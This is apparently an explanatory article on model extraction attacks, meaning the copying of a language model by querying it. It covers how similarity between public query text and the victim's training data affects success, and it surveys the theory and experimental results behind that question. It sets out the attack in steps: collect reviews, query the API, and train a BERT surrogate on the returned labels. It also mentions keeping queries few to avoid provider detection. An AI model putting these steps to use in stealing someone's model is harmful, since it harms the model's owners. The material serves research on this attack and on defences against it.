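# Stealing language models with public text: how similarity to the victim's data affects success

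## Copying a language model by querying it

Model extraction, also called model stealing or imitation, is the copying of a machine learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. The attacker sends inputs to the original, called the victim model, and trains a copy, called the surrogate, to give the same outputs. When the victim is a language model (here, any model that takes text as input, from a sentiment classifier to a chatbot), the cheapest inputs are texts that anyone can download, such as product reviews, news articles or Wikipedia. These texts rarely match the victim's training data. The effect of this mismatch matters to both the attacker and the owner, because if it makes the surrogate much worse, keeping the training data private also helps protect the model.

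*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) separately treats two related attacks that have different aims. In training data extraction, the attacker prompts a model until it reproduces passages it memorised during training. In parameter recovery, the attacker reconstructs the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that are set during training.

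### What the owner builds and what the attacker sees

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of general text, using exercises that need no human labels, such as filling in hidden words. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the research on this attack uses, learned from that exercise. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the pretrained network further on a smaller set of examples for one task or domain. People often have to label those examples by hand, which makes them expensive, and companies tend to keep them confidential.

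The owner then sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its output, usually for a small fee per query. The customer does not see the weights or the training data.

Suppose a company sells a sentiment classifier for reviews, and a customer sends it "The zip broke within a week, but the refund came quickly." Depending on the service, the classifier may return a soft label, which is the full list of probabilities (say, 62% negative and 38% positive), or a hard label, which is only the top answer ("negative").

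### Distillation

Training one model on another's outputs had a legitimate use before it was used as an attack. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the method and named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued for training on soft labels, which give a probability for every class, because the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a much larger chance than of being a carrot. A hard label names only one class, so it omits this ranking. To give these small probabilities more influence on training, Hinton and colleagues flattened the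 distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities.

In an experiment directly relevant to mismatched queries, they distilled a large network that recognised handwritten digits into a smaller one, after removing every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. The small network made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these occurred because a single setting, which controlled how readily the network answered "3" in general, was far too low. After the researchers raised it, the network classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits. However, the researchers chose the correction by looking at test performance, which an attacker without labelled examples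 could not do, and digits are much simpler than text. When the small network trained only on 7s and 8s, its error rate was 47.3%, and still 13.2% after a similar correction.

Distillation and model extraction can use the same training procedure, but they differ in what the person training the copy has to start with. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) note in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that work on distillation commonly assumes access to the teacher's internals and its original training data. An attacker normally has neither, and must find other text to send to the model.

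### The attack in order

With the review classifier as the victim, the attack runs as follows.

1. **Collect public text.** The attacker downloads some 22,000 Amazon product reviews. The source of the texts, together with the probability of drawing each one, is the query distribution. The attacker can ignore any star ratings, since the victim will supply the labels.
2. **Query the victim.** A script sends each review to the API.
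3. **Store the pairs.** The attacker saves every review next to the label that came back. The result is a training set that nobody had to label by hand.
4. **Train a surrogate.** The attacker downloads a pretrained network such as BERT and fine-tunes it to reproduce the stored labels.
5. **Test it.** The attacker runs the surrogate on reviews that played no part in training and compares its answers with the correct ones, with the victim's, or with both.

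Step 4 reduces a penalty, usually the cross-entropy. If the victim gives label k the probability p_k and the surrogate gives it q_k, the penalty for one review is −Σ p_k ln q_k. For the review about the zip, a surrogate that puts 90% on "negative" incurs a penalty of 0.94 against the soft label, while one that matches the victim's 62% incurs 0.66, the lowest value possible. Against the hard label, the penalty is lower at 90% (0.11) than at 62% (0.48). Hard labels therefore push the surrogate towards a confident answer on a review where the victim's probabilities were close.

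He, Lyu and colleagues carried out almost exactly this attack in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021). They fine-tuned a victim BERT on 22,142 American Trustpilot reviews, queried it with the same number of Amazon reviews, and fine-tuned a second BERT on the soft labels it returned. On held-out Trustpilot reviews, the victim was 85.5% accurate and the surrogate 85.3%. A surrogate trained only on hard labels reached 84.6%. The conditions favoured the attacker, since both models began from the same public network and both sets of text were reviews.

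An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can send. Researchers often state it as a multiple of the size of the victim's task training set, so 1x means as many queries as the owner had training examples. Across the four victims that He and colleagues attacked, 1x ranged from 7,098 to 520,000 queries, and the estimated bill at Google's prices ranged from $7.10 to $520. Attackers may also limit their queries for reasons other than cost. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) assumes an attacker who sends few queries to avoid alarming the provider and losing the account.

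### Accuracy and agreement

Step 5 can measure two different things. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the surrogate gives the correct answer. Agreement is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Many papers call agreement fidelity. Here is a deliberately weak victim, with two surrogates, on ten reviews:

| Review | Correct answer | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
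|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 3 | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| 4 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 5 | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| 6 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 7 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 8 | negative | positive | negative | positive |
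| 9 | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| 10 | negative | negative | negative | negative |

The victim answers six of ten items correctly. Surrogate A answers all ten correctly, for 100% accuracy, but matches the victim on only six, for 60% agreement. Surrogate B repeats every answer the victim gave, including the mistakes, so it has 100% agreement and 60% accuracy.

Accuracy and agreement constrain each other. If the victim's accuracy is a and the surrogate's is b, they must agree wherever both are right, which is at least a + b − 1 of the items. They must disagree wherever exactly one is right, so agreement cannot exceed 1 − |a − b|. For the Trustpilot victim at 85.5% and its surrogate at 85.3%, agreement could lie anywhere from 70.8% to 99.8%, so near-identical accuracy is weak evidence that the surrogate has copied the victim's particular behaviour. The range shrinks as both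 models approach 100% accuracy.

Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants an accurate, free substitute for a paid service, preferably without the victim's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance studies the surrogate to find inputs that will fool the victim, so it helps if the surrogate makes the same mistakes.

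Jagielski and colleagues also found a limit on agreement that better queries would not raise, because training involves chance in the starting weights and the order of the examples. They simulated an attacker who had the victim's exact training set, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and the same training settings, so that only those chance elements differed. Agreement reached only 93.4% on ordinary test pictures and 60.2% on images of random noise. Some of the gap between a surrogate and its victim therefore comes from chance rather than mismatched queries. Agreement also varies so much with the inputs that a claim about it means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used.

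### Three distributions

To call an attacker's text "similar" leaves open what it is similar to. The attack involves three collections of text, each with its own distribution:

- the victim's training data, which in the running example are Trustpilot reviews of companies;
- the attacker's queries, which are Amazon reviews of products;
- the inputs on which the attacker will use the copy, or on which a researcher will test it.

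Text is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the victim's task training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise, however similar it is. Amazon reviews and Wikipedia therefore both count as out-of-distribution. An attacker who already has in-distribution text lacks only the labels, and gets them by querying the victim.

Experimenters commonly test a surrogate on a held-out part of the victim's own dataset, as He and colleagues did. The victim's training data and the test inputs then come from the same distribution, so these experiments can't separate two possible advantages of in-distribution queries: they resemble the test inputs, and the victim is likely to label them accurately.

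Outside the laboratory, the queries that the victim labels most accurately may not be the ones with the best coverage. Queries have good coverage when they resemble a large share of the inputs the thief cares about closely enough for the surrogate to learn something about those inputs. For example, a thief who runs an electronics shop may want to sort customers' comments about headphones. Amazon reviews may resemble those comments more than the victim's training data do, and so give good coverage, but a victim trained on reviews of companies may label headphone reviews incorrectly. The thief could expect better labels but worse coverage from Trustpilot reviews.

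Papers on model stealing don't classify the attacker's data consistently. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by the data the attacker used: original data, data from the same problem domain but a different distribution, unrelated data, or no real data. When a researcher trains the victim on half of a dataset and queries it with the other half, some papers call the queries original data and others call them problem-domain data. Oliynyk and colleagues counted them as original, which agrees with the definition of in-distribution text above. They also found that attacks with problem-domain data, perhaps the most practical case for images, had been studied the least.

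### Early history

A survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, dates the first work on model stealing to 2005 and most of the literature to 2016 or later. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, prompted the later work. Its simplest attack copies a logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability p. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) equals that sum, each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown weights and constant, and d + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for them. Random inputs worked, so the choice of queries hardly mattered. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

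An attacker cannot recover a modern language model with a few lines of algebra. A surrogate trained on the victim's outputs learns how the victim behaves on the queried examples but may not match it on others, so the source of the queries matters.

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, collected 10,000 public tweets and sent them to a commercial service that classifies text as subjective or objective. A free account allowed 1,000 calls a day. They trained a small neural network on half of the labelled tweets and tested it on the other half, where its labels differed from the service's on about 13% of the items in each class. Because the queries and test inputs both came from Twitter, the result doesn't show how well the copy would match the service on the kind of text the service was trained on.

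Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks by leveraging public data*, queried classifiers of film reviews, news topics and question types with Wikipedia sentences chosen without regard to the victim's task. The classifiers returned only hard labels. The team then measured how often each copy agreed with its victim on held-out items from the victim's own dataset. With all 89,000 sentences, agreement reached 86.4% on IMDB film reviews, 90.1% on news and 77.8% on questions, compared with 53.2%, 35.5% and 21.6% for uniformly random input. Although Wikipedia was far from all three tasks, it worked much better than random input. It worked least well on questions, perhaps because an encyclopaedia contains few of them.

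Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) applied the attack to BERT in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*. They described the work of Pal and colleagues as the only earlier attempt on a language system, but overlooked an attempt involving tweets from the year before.

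## The mathematics of mismatched query text

Training reduces the surrogate's penalty on the attacker's queries but does not directly constrain its answers to anything else. Many different surrogates can therefore match the victim equally well on those queries and still differ from it elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how far apart such models can be. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own development items. On sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

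When people apply a model to unfamiliar data, both the inputs and the rule that connects inputs to labels can usually change. For example, "sick" is a complaint in a hotel review but may be praise in a skateboard review. In model extraction, the victim labels the attacker's queries, and if the attacker's goal is to agree with the victim, the victim's answers are also the correct labels when the copy is in use. The rule therefore stays the same, provided the owner does not change the model, and only the inputs shift. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call it a strong assumption that nobody can verify statistically, but here it holds because the victim defines the correct labels.

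It does not hold for accuracy, because the correct answers follow a different rule from the victim's. But the two models' accuracies can differ by at most the rate at which the models disagree, so a limit on disagreement is useful for both goals.

### The coverage bound

Let P_query(x) be the probability that the attacker draws text x as a query, and P_use(x) the probability that x comes up when the attacker uses the surrogate. Suppose that P_use(x) is at most C times P_query(x) for every text outside a set whose total probability under P_use is u. The texts on which the surrogate and victim disagree can then be split into two groups, according to whether they satisfy this bound.

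- On the covered texts, each one's probability in use is at most C times its probability among the queries. Added up, they contribute at most C times the disagreement on queries.
- On the uncovered texts, the two models might disagree every time. That contributes at most u.

The sum is the coverage bound:

disagreement in use ≤ C × (disagreement on queries) + u

Suppose C = 3, u = 10%, and the surrogate disagrees with the victim on 4% of queries. Disagreement on inputs in use is then at most 3 × 4% + 10% = 22%, so the two models agree on at least 78% of those inputs. The 4% has to be measured on fresh queries from the same source, because the surrogate may have memorised its training queries, which could make the rate on those much lower.

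The electronics shop gives a case with exactly these numbers. Suppose the attacker's queries and the shop's customer comments consist of three kinds of text, and that within each kind the two sources look alike:

| Kind of text | Share of queries | Share of use | Use ÷ queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short complaints | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Long reviews | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Questions about delivery | 0% | 10% | no limit |

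If all the disagreement on queries falls among the short complaints, the surrogate disagrees with the victim on a fifth of them (4% out of 20%). In use, a fifth of the complaints is 12% of all comments. In the worst case, the surrogate also disagrees on every delivery question, which brings the total to 22%. The bound therefore cannot be tightened without further assumptions. If the surrogate instead disagrees on 4% of every kind of text, including delivery questions, disagreement in use is also 4%.

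More queries from the same source can push disagreement on queries towards zero, but u stays at 10%, so the guarantee never gets better than 10%. To lower u, the attacker would have to find text about deliveries.

Querying with a very broad corpus eliminates u but makes C large. Suppose the attacker uses a huge mixed collection in which text like the shop's comments makes up 2%. Then C is 50, and 4% disagreement on the queries gives a bound of 200%, which guarantees nothing. The surrogate could disagree with the victim on every comment the shop receives and still disagree on only 2% of the queries. To get the bound back to 22%, the attacker would need to reduce disagreement on the queries to 0.44%.

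Applied literally to text, the bound is very pessimistic, because almost any passage longer than a sentence is unique. Practically no film review appears word for word in Wikipedia, so u is close to 100%, yet Pal and colleagues copied a classifier of film reviews fairly well with Wikipedia sentences. The bound doesn't account for the surrogate's ability to generalise, or apply what it learned from one text to a different one. Sorting texts into kinds, as the table does, accounts for some of this ability, but only by assuming that texts of the same kind are interchangeable.

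Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, studied a case where generalisation helps much more. If the function to be learned and the copy are both low-degree polynomials, a copy fitted on one distribution can work on another even where the ratio of their probabilities is unbounded. For example, anyone who knows the exact height of a straight line at two points between 0 and ½ can work out its height everywhere between ½ and 1 without querying there. The coverage bound would still count the interval from ½ to 1 as uncovered.

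### The Ben-David bound

The usual theory of learning across domains starts from what the models in question can tell apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that give one of two labels and come from a fixed class H, such as all networks of a given design. Translated to model extraction, with the victim's answers as the correct labels, their bound on a surrogate h is

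ε_use(h) ≤ ε_query(h) + ½D̂ + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The terms are as follows.

- **ε_use(h) and ε_query(h)** are the surrogate's rates of disagreement with the victim in use and on queries.
- **D̂** is an estimate of the divergence D between the two sources of text. For any two models in H, compare how often they disagree with each other on queries and how often they do so in use. D is twice the largest gap that any pair produces.
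- **The square root** allows for sampling error, since the estimate D̂ comes from m unlabelled texts from each source. Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible combination. The whole bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **λ** is the joint error. It is the lowest total error, on queries plus in use, that any single model in H can achieve.

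In ordinary applications, λ is difficult to handle because nobody can estimate it without labels from the new domain. If no model in H does well in both domains, learning from one helps little in the other. In model extraction, λ is zero whenever H can express the victim, because the victim is then a member of H and has zero disagreement with itself, both on the queries and in use. The remaining bound follows directly from the definition of D, which ranges over pairs of models that include the victim and the surrogate.

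An attacker who fine-tunes one BERT to copy another of the same design meets this condition. An attacker who copies a large model into a much smaller network may not meet it, in which case λ is the lowest total disagreement with the victim that a network of the smaller size could reach. When the copy is scored against the correct labels instead of the victim's, λ is at most the victim's error rate in use.

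D is a more useful measure of similarity than a direct comparison of the texts because it counts only differences on which two models in H could disagree. If two sources differ only in something that affects the output of no model in H, such as margin width, D is zero. Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing. They trained a linear classifier to tell reviews of one kind of product from another, and used its success as an approximate distance. They then trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of the other products and tested them on the clothing reviews. The classifiers made more errors when their training products were further from clothing by this measure.

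The experiment supports the ordering but not the numerical values. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues also left the sampling term out of their approximation. Their classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, so with 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source and δ = 5%, that term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews from each source.

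### Why the bounds are loose for large networks

Those classifiers only added up weights for common words and two-word phrases. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that the VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least as fast as the number of parameters times the number of layers, so the sampling term becomes enormous.

The divergence fails for another reason, which is that D covers every pair of networks in H, including pairs that ordinary training would almost never produce. A large network can easily distinguish Wikipedia sentences from product reviews, so H may contain one that gives the victim's answer on text resembling Wikipedia and the opposite answer on text resembling reviews. That network disagrees with the victim on none of the Wikipedia queries and all of the reviews, so ½D reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous. D is also infeasible to compute exactly for neural networks,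 and approximations underestimate it, so a bound calculated from them may be too low.

Breitholtz and Johansson tested how such guarantees perform under good conditions. They calculated four bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The labelling rule was the same in both domains, and every input that could appear in use could also appear in training. All four bounds exceeded 1. Some became informative when the researchers measured how far the network's weights moved from a partly trained version of itself, instead of from a starting point chosen without seeing any data. The tightest bound they could estimate from the available data weighted each training example by how much more common it was in use than in training, which is the ratio in the coverage bound.

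Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid the worst-case pair by bounding the error of one particular trained model. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic cannot disagree much with the first model on the new data, the true labels probably don't either. An attacker could test a surrogate this way by training a critic to agree with it on the queries and disagree with it on the shop's comments, without sending any of those comments to the victim.

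Across 11 image datasets, the most cautious version of this bound held every time for models trained in the ordinary way, but it overestimated the error by 28 percentage points on average. Four competing methods gave closer estimates, but their predicted error was at least as high as the real error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the true labels disagree with the model's predictions no more than the critic does. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), a poorly trained critic makes the bound look tighter when it may be false.

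### A linear classifier with strange edges

None of these bounds explains why Wikipedia worked as well as it did for Pal and colleagues. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that does. Inputs are points on a square chart with x running from 0 to 100. The victim divides the chart into two classes with a boundary, but its task involves only inputs with x between 20 and 80. The attacker wants to copy the boundary in that range but does not know where the range begins or ends.

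In the simplest version, the boundary is one straight line through the origin, y = αx, across the whole chart. The attacker only has to find the slope α, which Shafran and colleagues estimate takes two data points. The slope is the same at x = 5 as at x = 50, so these points can come from anywhere, and out-of-distribution queries work as well as in-distribution ones.

In the second version, the boundary is unchanged between 20 and 80, but at each edge it follows a different line that does not pass through the origin. Each new line has its own slope and intercept, which adds four parameters for a total of five, so the attacker now needs at least six data points. A query at x = 5 gives information about the left-hand line but none about α. In the third version, each edge has two unrelated line segments, so there are nine parameters and the attacker needs at least ten points. The victim behaves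 identically on its task in all three versions.

These counts understate the queries a real attacker would need, because they treat each data point as an exact position on the boundary. A hard label reveals only which side of the boundary a point lies on, so locating each position would take a series of queries. The comparison still holds. Dissimilar text is useful when the victim behaves on it as it does on its own task, and becomes useless as the two behaviours grow unrelated.

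Some sentiment classifiers assign each word a weight and add up the weights. The sentence "The bridge was a failure" is nothing like a headphone review, but such a victim scores it with the same weight for "failure" that it would use in one. An attacker who sees soft labels for enough sentences can solve for the weight of every word in them, much as Tramèr and colleagues solved for the weights of a logistic regression. If "refund" never appears in the Wikipedia queries, its weight stays unknown. Extracting this kind of victim therefore depends on how well the queries cover its vocabulary, and Wikipedia can cover it well without containing any reviews.

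BERT also responds to word order and context, so its behaviour on encyclopaedia sentences might or might not carry over. The example doesn't show which is more common in practice. Nobody trains an ordinary classifier to behave strangely outside its task, and Shafran and colleagues had to build such victims for their experiments.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Shafran and colleagues also model the extreme case, in which a query is useful only if it lands in the task region. They represent the victim's data and the attacker's queries as two normal distributions (bell curves) and measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one curve into the other. As this distance grows, the chance that a query lands in the useful overlap drops quickly.

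In a numerical version, both curves have the same width, and a query counts as useful if it lies within two standard deviations of the victim's centre. The Wasserstein distance is then the distance between the centres. The last column applies the coverage bound, with C fixed at 3, to the same curves for an attacker who will use the copy on the victim's kind of data.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Useful queries | Use left uncovered (u) |
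|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 16% | 87% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% |

When the query and victim curves are one standard deviation apart, the attacker wastes few queries, but those queries already fail to cover more than a quarter of the victim's use. This is because they become sparse on the far side of the victim's curve, where much of its data lies.

Text varies along many dimensions, which makes a mismatch more harmful. If the curves have ten independent dimensions and a useful query must lie within two standard deviations of the victim's mean on each, a perfectly matched attacker's queries are useful 63% of the time. If the queries are shifted by one standard deviation on every dimension, the rate falls to 17%.

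This overlap is difficult to measure for a real model. Shafran and colleagues tried by sending random texts and counting those on which the victim was more than 90% confident. For a BERT trained on MNLI, they report that 0.01% qualified with the temperature set to 2, which makes the victim less confident. At the normal setting of 1, 45% qualified. Changing the temperature doesn't bring random texts any closer to real sentences, so neither figure is a good estimate of the chance of hitting in-distribution text by luck.

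### Learning a model from its own text

The attacks discussed so far require the attacker to supply text that may not match the victim's data. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that for one large family of text generators, the attacker needs no outside text.

Here a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of O possible tokens. Each beginning of a sequence, called a history, has its own distribution over continuations. The model has rank S if, at every length, all of these distributions are weighted sums of at most S of them. Suppose one history leads to a complaint 80% of the time and to praise 20% of the time, and another has the percentages reversed. A third history that leads to each half the time is an equal blend of the two, so it adds nothing to the rank.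 Models of rank S include every hidden Markov model with S hidden states, which generates text by moving at random between states and emitting a token from each.

The attacker may make conditional queries, in which it chooses any history and receives a random continuation from the model's distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − η, Liu and Moitra's algorithm produces a copy within η of the victim in total variation distance, so the probabilities the two assign to any event differ by at most η. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. An earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues worked only for models that met an extra condition.

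The algorithm first has the victim write text and collects histories from it. It estimates how the victim continues each history, then picks at most S histories of each length whose continuations can be combined to approximate those of nearly all the others. To generate a sentence, the copy represents the current text as a weighted sum of the chosen histories and updates the weights after every token. A simple way of correcting the weights can double the error at each step, multiplying it by about a million over 20 tokens. Liu and Moitra correct the weights by minimising a different measure of distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so each token adds to the error rather than multiplying it.

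The attacker must be able to choose the histories. Some hidden Markov models encode problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples alone. An attacker could not copy these models efficiently from samples of the victim's output, however many it collected, but could do so by choosing its queries.

The attacker needs no corpus because the victim generates the histories from its own distribution. Liu and Moitra also measure the copy's error on that distribution, so the query and test distributions match by construction. In the coverage bound, C is therefore 1 and u is 0.

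The theorem guarantees less to an attacker who wants the copy for a narrow purpose. A total error of 1% could fall entirely on legal contracts if these make up 1% of what the victim writes, and the copy would then be useless to a law firm. The attacker could aim for a smaller η, which takes more queries, or prompt the victim with the opening of a contract, which requires knowing what one looks like. The theorem also does not apply directly to a sentiment classifier, which returns labels rather than text that an attacker could reuse.

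Whether it applies to modern chatbots depends on their structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that a range of real models are approximately low-rank in their logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities), and that a model's answers on nonsense text carry information about how it continues ordinary text. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they give an algorithm that provably learns such models in polynomial time if the attacker can request the logits after any sequence of tokens. They ran a simplified version on a very small model trained on children's stories, and the copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about an upset baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

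The theorem requires a better low-rank fit than researchers have measured in real models. The average error of a rank-d approximation has to be as small as 1 divided by a high power of d. In OLMo2-1b, an open model that Golowich and colleagues measured, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as large.

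## Experiments that vary the source of the query text

Researchers test how much mismatched queries matter by copying the same victim several times, using queries from a different source each time. To relate the results to similarity, they also need a way to measure how alike two collections of text are.

### Measures of similarity

The simplest measures count shared words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and n-gram recall overlap is the share of the n-grams in the test text that also appear in the queries. Suppose the test text is "The refund came very late" and the attacker's only query is "The refund came back late on Friday". Four of the five words in the test text also appear in the query, so the one-word overlap is 80%. The query contains two of the test text's four two-word sequences, "the refund" and "refund came", so the two-word overlap is 50%. It does not contain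 the full five-word sentence, so the five-word overlap is 0%.

The denominator of recall is the length of the test text. Dividing by the query's seven words would give 57% instead of 80%. Extra queries can raise recall but never lower it, so a comparison of two sources is fair only if the attacker sends a similar amount of text from each.

Word overlap ignores meaning. "The film was not good, it was terrible" and "The film was not terrible, it was good" have a single-word overlap of 100% but opposite meanings, while "I got my money back" shares no words with "The refund arrived", which means nearly the same thing. Longer n-grams pick up some differences in style, but each n-gram is so rare that most counts are close to zero.

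Overlap also doesn't measure difficulty. A query teaches the surrogate little if the surrogate would already answer it as the victim does, even if the query closely resembles the test text. *DeltaPrompts* (2026) reports this for models that answer questions about charts and documents. On most prompts in the datasets examined, the large and small models already gave the same distribution of answers, and training on those prompts soon stopped helping.

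A measure based on embeddings handles paraphrase better. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists measures how different the texts are. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) describes a method that compares each sentence in a small specialised collection with about 31 million general ones and keeps the six nearest. The result depends on the network, which may place a complaint about headphones near praise for them because both concern headphones.

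Another way to measure the distance between the two collections is to train a classifier to tell them apart, as Ben-David and colleagues did with product reviews. If the classifier mislabels a fraction e of new texts, the usual distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. A strong classifier might perfectly separate both Wikipedia and news from product reviews. Both would then be at distance 2, so this measure would not show which is closer to the reviews.

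### Four classifiers queried with reviews and news

*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* and the paper by He and colleagues report largely the same experiment, with four BERT victims. One rated Trustpilot reviews on a five-point scale, one sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative, one sorted AG News articles into four topics, and one sorted blog posts into ten. The attacker queried each victim with text from the victim's own source, online reviews (which the papers mostly describe as Amazon reviews), or CNN and Daily Mail articles. The surrogates were also BERT models and learned from soft labels.

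The table gives accuracy on held-out items from the victim's own dataset. For the same-source row, the researchers trained the victim on one half of each dataset and used the other half as queries.

| Queries | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 85.53% | 95.57% | 94.47% | 97.07% |
| Same source, 1x | 86.53% | 95.61% | 94.38% | 95.64% |
| Reviews, 0.1x | 79.95% | 92.39% | 86.57% | 36.83% |
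| Reviews, 0.5x | 84.21% | 93.25% | 87.31% | 84.59% |
| Reviews, 1x | 85.15% | 94.06% | 88.63% | 88.16% |
| Reviews, 5x | 85.82% | 94.95% | 91.27% | 92.75% |
| News, 0.1x | 79.20% | 88.24% | 89.13% | 18.04% |
| News, 0.5x | 84.18% | 89.76% | 89.84% | 32.92% |
| News, 1x | 84.15% | 91.06% | 90.47% | 83.13% |
| News, 5x | 85.46% | 93.13% | 92.26% | 87.64% |

Copies trained with same-source queries were about as accurate as the victims. The largest loss was 1.4 percentage points, on blog posts. Querying each victim with its own training texts instead of the other half of the dataset raised the copy's accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and did not help on Trustpilot. An attacker who has other text from the same source therefore gains little from having the exact texts the owner used.

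The Trustpilot copy was a point more accurate than its victim. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* attributes such gains to soft labels, which make a network less likely to become overconfident about individual training examples.

He, Chen and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* that outside queries always did worse than same-source queries, even when the outside set was larger (5x). More outside text did improve the copy. Going from 1x to 5x with the better of the two outside sources roughly halved the remaining gap in each task. On Yelp, for example, the gap fell from 1.6 points to 0.7 with about two million additional queries.

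The source of the queries affected the copies' accuracy more than the victim's design did. He et al. kept a BERT surrogate and news queries for the AG News task but replaced the victim with each of five other pretrained networks. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 89.3% to 90.5%, while querying the original victim with text from the same source as its training data gave about 94.5%.

### How well overlap predicts accuracy

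*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* reports a positive correlation between word overlap and the copy's accuracy. The next table lists the overlap between queries and test items and the accuracy lost relative to the victim, both at 1x.

| Victim | Queries | One-word overlap | Five-word overlap | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | Reviews | 60.86% | 2.57% | 0.38 |
| Trustpilot | News | 51.28% | 0.12% | 1.38 |
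| Yelp | Reviews | 52.68% | 2.64% | 1.51 |
| Yelp | News | 38.69% | 0.19% | 4.51 |
| AG News | Reviews | 68.22% | 0.53% | 5.84 |
| AG News | News | 72.13% | 1.24% | 4.00 |
| Blog posts | Reviews | 47.21% | 0.73% | 8.91 |
| Blog posts | News | 44.76% | 0.06% | 13.94 |

For every victim, the source with the higher one-word overlap gave the better copy, and that source also had the higher five-word overlap. The same source did better at the other three budgets, although on Trustpilot at 0.5x the difference was less than one review out of 2,767.

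This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are only two outside sources, which allows just one comparison per victim. A measure unrelated to success would pick the better source for all four victims one time in 16. The four budgets are not independent tests, since they all use the same two sources. Matching by genre would also make the same predictions as word overlap, because reviews worked better for both review classifiers and news worked better for the news classifier. Only the blog victim, whose text is neither reviews nor news, could separate the effect of genre from that of word overlap, and its overlaps with the two sources differ by just 2.5 points.

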